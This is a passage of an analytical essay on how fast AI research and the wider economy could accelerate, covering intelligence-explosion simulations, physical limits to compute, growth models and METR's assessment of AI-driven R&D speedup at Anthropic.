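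Davidson has since questioned the first adjustment. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he said his median values imply that tenfold growth in effective compute makes AI researchers about 4 times as productive. He got 2.2 when he recalculated this from AI 2027's survey of researchers and a separate estimate of how much computing power separates a weaker expert from a stronger one. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to improvements in capability.

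On the other hand, a commenter argued that an AI smarter than any person could make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make. Data on human researchers wouldn't capture that. Davidson agreed that this could make intelligence more valuable above the human range than within it, which would raise r.

Estimates for other kinds of software vary widely. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite Epoch AI estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best solution under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. They see about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, slightly below the 60% in the later simulation.

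Chip research has had better returns, with each doubling of all its inputs leading to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson and colleagues still think r is likely to be comfortably above 1 after adjusting for the share of that work AI could take over, the value of better AI and the approach of physical limits. For chip production, they expect robots that can build more robots to keep r above 1, because twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones and could also improve the design.

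If several feedback loops operate together, their values of r add up. Software progress with an r of 0.7 would slow down on its own, but together with chip research at an r of 2 it would accelerate. This acceleration could start slowly because the chip loops have much longer delays.

A high r can't last in any field. Human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, as more people produced more food and more ideas for producing it. Davidson and colleagues use this as an example of accelerating growth, but expect r to fall below 1 eventually in every such process, for instance because of physical limits.

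### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. These are the chances that a given amount of AI progress happens within a year or within four months:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to 60% and 20%. Ten years of progress in one year is much less likely than three years' worth, because it needs both high returns and a distant limit. About 58% of the draws have an r above 1, and 60% put the limit more than ten years of progress away. If the two are independent, both hold in about 35% of draws. The simulation's figure is only about half that because progress slows long before software reaches the limit.

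Another version starts before full automation and lets AI speed up research gradually over five years. It gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year, which is surprisingly high given that weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. But Davidson and Houlden also gave this version a higher r and a more distant limit, because it starts earlier. Davidson told a commenter that with the same inputs, the gradual version produces slower progress.

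Companies would probably keep buying chips during the explosion. Davidson guessed that extra chips could make the later part of the explosion 2 to 3 times as fast but wouldn't add much to total progress, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1. Ten years of progress might then take six months instead of twelve. More chips would raise the top speed and make the slowdown come sooner.

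The paper illustrates six years of progress with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, might end up with 30 million that are far better than any human and think at 120 times human speed.

### A limit on a year's progress

The paper's conclusion that 30 years of progress won't fit into one year, barring a fundamental change in AI research, follows from how much progress is left. If 12 orders of magnitude remain and the recent pace is one a year, no single year can contain more than 12 years of progress. In general:

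highest average speed-up = orders of magnitude left ÷ (orders of magnitude per year at the recent pace × length of the period in years)

The shorter the period, the weaker the limit:

| Period | Highest average speed-up if 12 orders of magnitude remain |
|---|---|
| One year | 12× |
| One month | 144× |
| One week | about 630× |
| One day | about 4,400× |

This is closer to a real upper bound than the other limits on speed, because it applies to every method of increasing effective compute. But it is little help to anyone who needs to respond within a month.

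How many years of progress 12 orders of magnitude represent also depends on the baseline growth rate. If effective compute already grows 50-fold a year, as some newer estimates imply, they represent only about seven years. Capabilities could also improve faster than effective compute, which Davidson and Houlden consider the more likely way for 30 years of progress to happen in one year.

The main weakness is that the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of how much room is left.

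### How much room is left

The fullest set of estimates comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note:

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | How efficiently people learn, and guesses about how far AI could improve on that |
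| Chip technology | About 6 | The minimum energy needed to erase information |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity and the solar energy available on Earth |
| Chip production in space | A further 9 | The total energy output of the sun |

Software and chip technology together would allow about 19 orders of magnitude. Adding chip production on Earth brings the total to 24, and using all the sun's energy brings it to 33. These figures are rough: *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses 12 for software in its main text and 13 in its summary.

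The estimate for chip technology has the firmest basis. Landauer's limit, a result from physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips performed about 10^13 operations per joule when the note appeared, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude for improvement.

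Today's type of chip would stop improving well before it reached Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that it could become 50 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as it is now. Going further would require a new kind of chip. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could in principle do better.

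The estimate for chip production treats energy as the only constraint. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could grow about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Solar power in space could add a factor of a billion. These calculations leave out materials and construction time, so they describe how far progress could eventually go and are of little use for predicting progress in any particular year.

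Software has no equivalent of Landauer's limit, so Davidson and colleagues start with human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assumed that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would need 10^29 operations to train. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, human learning would be five orders of magnitude more efficient than GPT-6's training.

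The later simulation assumes 10^28 operations for the first AI that can automate all AI research, and allows for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude. A company that built such an AI with less computation would have less left to gain. With 10^26 operations, the gap to human learning would be only two orders of magnitude.

The harder question is how much better than a brain a learning system could be. Davidson and Houlden list several possible improvements and guess how much each would be worth:

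| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000× |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Escaping the physical constraints on brains | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3–10× |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
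| Better communication than human language | 3–10× |

Some evidence supports the first of these. A brain has about 10^14 connections, but at one piece of data a second it takes in only about 10^9 pieces in thirty years. Research on language models suggests that a model should learn from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. By that standard, people live far too briefly to make full use of their brains. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that an ideally trained system could match a brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. This assumes that brains follow the same rule as language models, which they may not.

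Multiplying the low guesses together gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives their range of 6 to 16.

A commenter on LessWrong asked why fundamentally better algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million times. Davidson replied that this part was "especially ungrounded". He had asked various people to guess the gains and then asked others to review the numbers. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

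He then reran the simulation with up to 16 orders of magnitude of possible improvement beyond the brain. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 years of progress in four months, an average of 45 times the recent pace, rose from roughly zero to about 10%. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, because that much progress rarely reaches the limit.

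Epoch AI's best-supported examples of gains in training efficiency are no larger than about two orders of magnitude, but they don't rule out software improving by 10 or more. They measure how much less computing power it takes to reach an old level of capability. Those savings can't continue for long, because a highly capable AI can't be trained with almost no computation. There may be much more room to get better results from the same computing power, though nobody in the discussion knew of good data on that. Improvements of more than 10 orders of magnitude have also happened in computer hardware. Ho and colleagues note that microprocessors now do about a quadrillion times (15 orders of magnitude) as many computations per unit of energy as the ENIAC computer of 1946, although that improvement took eight decades.

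Progress could also stop far below these limits. Ord notes that neural networks might reach the best they can do even though other kinds of algorithm could do much better, or that AI might lack the data to learn certain skills. Another LessWrong commenter argued that much recent progress came from using up the text on the internet, which can happen only once. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. AI researchers would have to create their own training data, and he thinks, but has not established, that material aimed at specific skills could work better than internet text.

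If software does reach its limit first, progress might speed up again later. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. AI then automates chip research and chip production, which speed up slowly at first but eventually become extremely fast because they have so much room left to improve. In that case, the fastest progress might come years after the slowdown in software.

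## How much faster the rest of the world could change

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay in which Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, compares today's computers with those of the early 1970s. A desktop now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of that time, or about 27 doublings, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since then, which is fewer than two doublings.

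The rest of the world could also lag behind AI progress. An AI might design a new drug or a better battery in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test it, build the factory, get permission to sell it and persuade people to use it. Predictions range from an economy that barely speeds up to one that doubles every few weeks, largely because forecasters disagree about which of these steps AI can shorten.

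### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given quality falls tenfold and companies have 2.5 times as many chips to run it on. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has.

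More research doesn't bring proportionally more progress, so they work out how much they would need from essentially the same equation that Tadepalli applies to AI research:

growth rate of technology = αS^λ A^(−β)

S is research effort across all fields, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ, the allowance for duplicated work, is set at 0.75, and β, the degree to which ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. To make progress ten times as fast overnight, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. To keep up that pace for a decade, it then has to grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by another 29, for a total rise of about 600-fold.

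They round this up to 1,000 and add another factor of ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their cautious scenario, with no software feedback loop and no growth in training compute, AI research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. (Elsewhere they put the cautious figure at ten billion. Either is far more than 10,000.)

The extra factor of ten is the weakest part of this argument, because the need for experiments could limit science as computing power might limit AI research. If labour and experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labour would only double the pace of science until people built more laboratories.

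MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and could replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computational biology could advance much faster than particle physics and drug development. But a century of progress made up mostly of mathematics would feel very different from the last century's, which included penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons.

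The phrase "a century in a decade" also sounds more extreme than the growth rate behind it. In their model, technology normally raises productivity by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. For the same increase to happen in ten years, productivity would have to grow by roughly 13% a year. No economy at the technological frontier has grown that fast, but that rate is still far slower than doubling every month.

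### Why biology might go 10 times as fast but not 100

The best-known estimate for a single field is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who worked in biology before AI, guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

He starts by observing that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same small group of people often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many of these discoveries don't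 depend on one another, many talented AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei doubts that progress could be 100 times as fast, at least at first, because experiments take time. Cells grow at their own pace, animal studies take months, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to plan the next. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

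Both of those would be at least 100 times the normal pace, so the difference between them has to come from the fixed delay. Suppose a new kind of treatment needs four animal studies in a row, each lasting six months. The sequence takes two years, however many laboratories work on it. A decade has room for several such sequences in a row, and thousands could run side by side, but a single year is too short for even one. Biology could therefore reach an average speed over a decade that it couldn't reach in its first year.

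Clinical trials could limit how much AI speeds up medicine. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs about four times as many patients, and the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. If AI produced drugs with large, obvious benefits, testing might take about a year in total. This seems plausible for vaccines and treatments for infections. It seems less plausible for treatments against ageing, whose benefits take decades to appear, unless researchers find a reliable earlier sign that they work.

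Others think the estimate is too low. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objected that the estimate seems to assume AI stays slightly smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years, with no argument for why progress would stop there. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote. He expects AI to build more powerful AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He is probably right about experiments that have to wait for cells to divide, but a much smarter AI might find ways to do without them. Amodei accepts that intelligence will increasingly get around such obstacles.

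### Factories that build factories

Better science changes the physical world only when somebody builds something, and the number of workers has always limited how fast things can be built. If a country doubled its factories, it would have nobody to staff the new ones. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this shortage of workers is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If robots run by AI could do all industrial work, an economy could put most of its output into building more robots and factories.

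Binder uses US government tables for 2017 to estimate how fast this would go. The tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. This rate is roughly the new capital the economy can make in a year, after replacing what has worn out, divided by the capital it already has. The calculation finds the mix of industries that maximizes this ratio.

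The economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included, compared with about 23 years for the world economy at 3% growth. Robots and chips are a small part of the total, so making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time. Even if people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, the economy would double every 20 months.

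These figures assume that nobody improves on the production methods of 2017, so they are not a maximum. They also describe an economy that is already automated, and the first few years of the transition would be slower. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

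Robot makers are far from that today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type of robot, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. Suppliers of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, can currently support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That limit is 30 times current humanoid output, and Epoch AI expects it to rise. To reach 10 million a year, humanoid production would have to double about nine times. Binder counts robots of every shape, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first stage could easily take longer than it does in his simulation.

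Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, until the supply of people runs short. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year with current technology. In the third, machines that assemble things from individual molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same stages in *When will AI transform the physical world*, including the case for weekly doubling and the limits from natural resources.

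The yearly doubling estimate has much better support than the weekly one. It is based on existing factories, although nobody has run them without people. The weekly estimate is based on living things that reproduce quickly, so it has the same weakness as the fruit-fly comparison in the estimate of 100 times the recent pace.

### Three growth modes and the next one

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson arrived at a doubling time of days without any assumption about robots. He fitted a curve to estimates of the size of the world economy over two million years. The curve has three periods of roughly steady growth. The economy doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 909 years with farming, and every 6.3 years with industry.

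Farming therefore grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If another transition brought a similar jump, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 16 days (dividing by 144) or 9 days (dividing by 246).

Three periods contain only two transitions, which are too few to show how much a third might differ. The result also depends heavily on the 6.3-year doubling time, which comes from the fitted curve and implies growth of nearly 12% a year, a rate the world economy has never sustained. At 3% growth, the economy doubles every 23 years, which makes industry only about 39 times as fast as farming. Hanson's method then gives a next doubling time of between five weeks and seven months. The result is made more uncertain by the figures for the distant past, which are mostly guesses based on population.

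The history supports the claim that growth rates can change enormously. Someone who had studied the farming era and concluded that the economy could never double in less than several centuries would have been badly wrong. But we can't predict from the history when the next jump will come, how big it will be or whether AI will cause it.

More recent history points the other way. Electricity, engines, computers and the internet all automated a great deal of work, yet growth in American income per person stayed at about 2% a year.

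### Why free software might add only 2% to the economy

Jones explains this steadiness with what economists call weak links. In 1986, a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although nearly everything else on it worked. If the economy is like this, making one part vastly better adds little to total output, because the other parts still limit it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed:

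new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With a σ of 0.5, the formula gives 1/0.98, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% bigger.

They also consider a much larger change. About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, and they suppose that AI takes over half of that work, meaning everything people do at a computer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the exponent 0.43. Output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or about 19% (the paper rounds it to 18%). The table applies the formula to three shares of the economy:

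| Share of GDP that becomes free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| 33% (all computer-based work) | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 95% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

The 19% gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation leaves everyone who used to do that work idle. If they moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the amount of work done in those jobs would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48%, even without any extra machines.

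Binder uses this to argue that weak links would hardly slow an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, the whole workforce could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that AI would have learned to do the last task too by then. This works if most people can learn the remaining jobs quickly. If the last 5% were brain surgery and the repair of chip-making machines, workers would need years of training before they could move.

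Jones and Tonetti's main result comes from a simulation in which workers change tasks and automation produces new ideas that make further automation easier. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. This is singular growth, so the date shows when the model breaks down. Even so, an explosion within 35 years is a remarkable result for a paper about how weak links restrain explosive growth.

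The simulation's historical data are less certain than its precise figures suggest. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at their respective tasks. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

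Critics mostly accept the model but dispute its dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, and argues that it should be at least 30% because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

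The date when machines can do the last tasks seems at least as important. In the simulation, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Binder's calculation starts at that point, because he assumes AI that can do everything a worker can. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from 70 years of tractors, assembly lines and computers, none of which could learn a new job from instructions. Their model could therefore be entirely right about weak links and still be wrong about the timing by decades.

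Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software might do little for economic growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

### Permission and habit

Some steps are slow because people and institutions change slowly, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, and argue that adoption will take decades however quickly the methods improve.

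Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In a survey from August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

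That survey is more than two years old, and Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also expects AI that can do any job to spread less like cars or trains and more like skilled workers joining the economy. A company can hire a skilled worker without rebuilding anything, whereas the electric motor needed a new kind of factory. I expect this to hold for work AI can do entirely on its own. Where a doctor or an official has to check each result, the old organisation stays in place and works at its old speed.

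Regulation could stop an industrial explosion in one country, but Binder doubts that it could stop one everywhere, because the profits would be enormous and production would move to whichever state or country allowed it. Amodei, however, notes that regulation and misplaced fears have substantially reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work well technically. He is therefore less confident about faster economic growth than about faster biology.

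MacAskill and Moorhouse see human slowness mainly as a danger. They suggest that if technology moved ten times as fast while people thought at their usual speed, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would have a tenth of the usual time to regulate each new technology, and might block everything or approve it without proper review.

### What has shown up so far

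The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 measures of the American economy that should rise if AI is causing explosive growth. In June 2026, it rated two as strong evidence, three as mild evidence and seven as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct measures, were both neutral.

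The lab fits a trend to the data up to 2019 and simulates how each measure might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A measure counts as mild evidence if it is higher than in 80% of the simulations, and strong evidence if it is higher than in 95%. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 measures would pass the 80% threshold. The two measures that count as strong evidence are the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were rising long before the current AI boom, so we can learn little about AI from them. Growth in electricity generation has risen slightly, which counts as mild evidence, but it might be more informative because data centres need a lot of power.

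These figures make it unlikely that AI has already transformed the economy, but they don't rule out that a fast-growing automated sector has emerged. Suppose that fully automated industry made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year. It would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.8 points in the fourth, both within normal year-to-year variation. In the seventh year, it would add more than 6 points.

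## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

National statistics may not show AI's effect for years, but AI companies can look for it in their own research. The most detailed public estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after METR sent a team into Anthropic that August. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

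### What METR measured

The team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They used about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models.

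The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The estimate depends a lot on how the analysis is done:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the pace before |
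|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption gives results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore not enough to tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling.

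METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

However, the unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no faster trend afterwards, but the newer internal models don't fit that pattern. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic report.

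Here too, the result depends on the baseline period. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, but it covers nineteen. It also starts almost exactly when the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster. If Anthropic followed that industry trend, its models are now improving about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024.

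### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on AI's share, so the 80% figure is METR's own judgement, not a measurement.

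AI progress has accelerated sharply before for another reason. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability show faster progress than a straight trend from 2023 would predict, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models have risen two to three times as fast as scores for other models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress as much as METR observed, whether people or AI invented it.

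The progress multiplier, which compares today's pace with the pace humans would manage alone, depends heavily on AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, the multiplier is about 1.7 when AI caused 80% of the increase, but only 1.3 when it caused half. If the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 and AI caused half of the increase, the multiplier is less than 1.2.

For now, AI mostly contributes by helping human researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon be able to.

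### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where this affected its conclusions but could not disclose the evidence itself.

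Anthropic's explanation was that publishing these details could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with benchmark scores that can't settle the question because they fit anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Full publication might not have settled it either, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety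 and making models more capable.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR as finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions matter most here, because they removed the details of this analysis, which anyone trying to set an upper limit on the speed of AI progress would want to see. Even if the finding is correct, it covers only one company and one year, and it doesn't show how much faster progress could become before a bottleneck appears.

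### Tasks with clear answers

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", because a benchmark needs tasks that someone can state precisely and grade. Recent training methods also work best on these tasks, because a computer can check the answers. A computer can't check a choice of research direction this way, and researchers might not learn the result for months.

Two weeks after the assessment, METR published new tests that show the difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other,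 models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A high score can also overstate how useful a model's work is. In an earlier study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests.

Anthropic's measurements show a similar gap, although they suggest that it is closing. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The goal and the scoring are fixed in advance, so few research tasks are better specified.

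A second test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time.

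The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, and an AI judged the choices. A model that chose better than people only when they were making mistakes would still be useful to work with, but that would not be enough reason to put it in charge of research.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

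If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates that this speedup of researchers, or labour uplift, is now around a factor of 10 at Anthropic.

Her argument begins with training compute. It hasn't grown any faster than before, so better software has to account for the whole acceleration in effective compute. Suppose that software used to supply a share s of progress. For the total to double, software must now improve

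1 + 1/s

times as fast as it did. With a share of one half, that is 3 times as fast, and with a share of two thirds it is 2.5 times. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI hasn't given them more of it. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that weights labour and computing power equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

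Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic used to make up for their loss by hiring more people and buying more chips, but those increases are too slow for the new pace. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing to maintain the speed. Suppose the faster pace has so far brought one more doubling of software efficiency than the old pace would have. If the returns to research are 1.2, the median in Forethought's simulation, the company now needs 1.8 times as much labour to progress at the same speed, so an uplift of 6 would have to grow to about 11.

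Cotra settles on a speedup of roughly tenfold and calls this very uncertain. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. That would be worth more than giving each researcher nine assistants.

The result is sensitive to every step of the calculation. If software previously supplied half of progress, and before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the uplift needed is about 3 for a 1.4-fold rise in the overall pace, as in METR's analysis of all developers' models, and 25 for a tripling. Jared Kaplan's remark that most recent gains in capability came from better algorithms suggests that software's share is above one half. At 80%, a doubled pace would require an uplift of about 5, rather than the 9 required at one half.

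The square-root rule is the most debatable assumption, because it treats labour as a fairly good substitute for experiments. The constant-elasticity formula from the discussion of scarce computing power gives different answers, depending on ρ, where a more negative value means that the two are harder to substitute. The table shows the labour uplift needed, with equal weights and before allowing for harder ideas:

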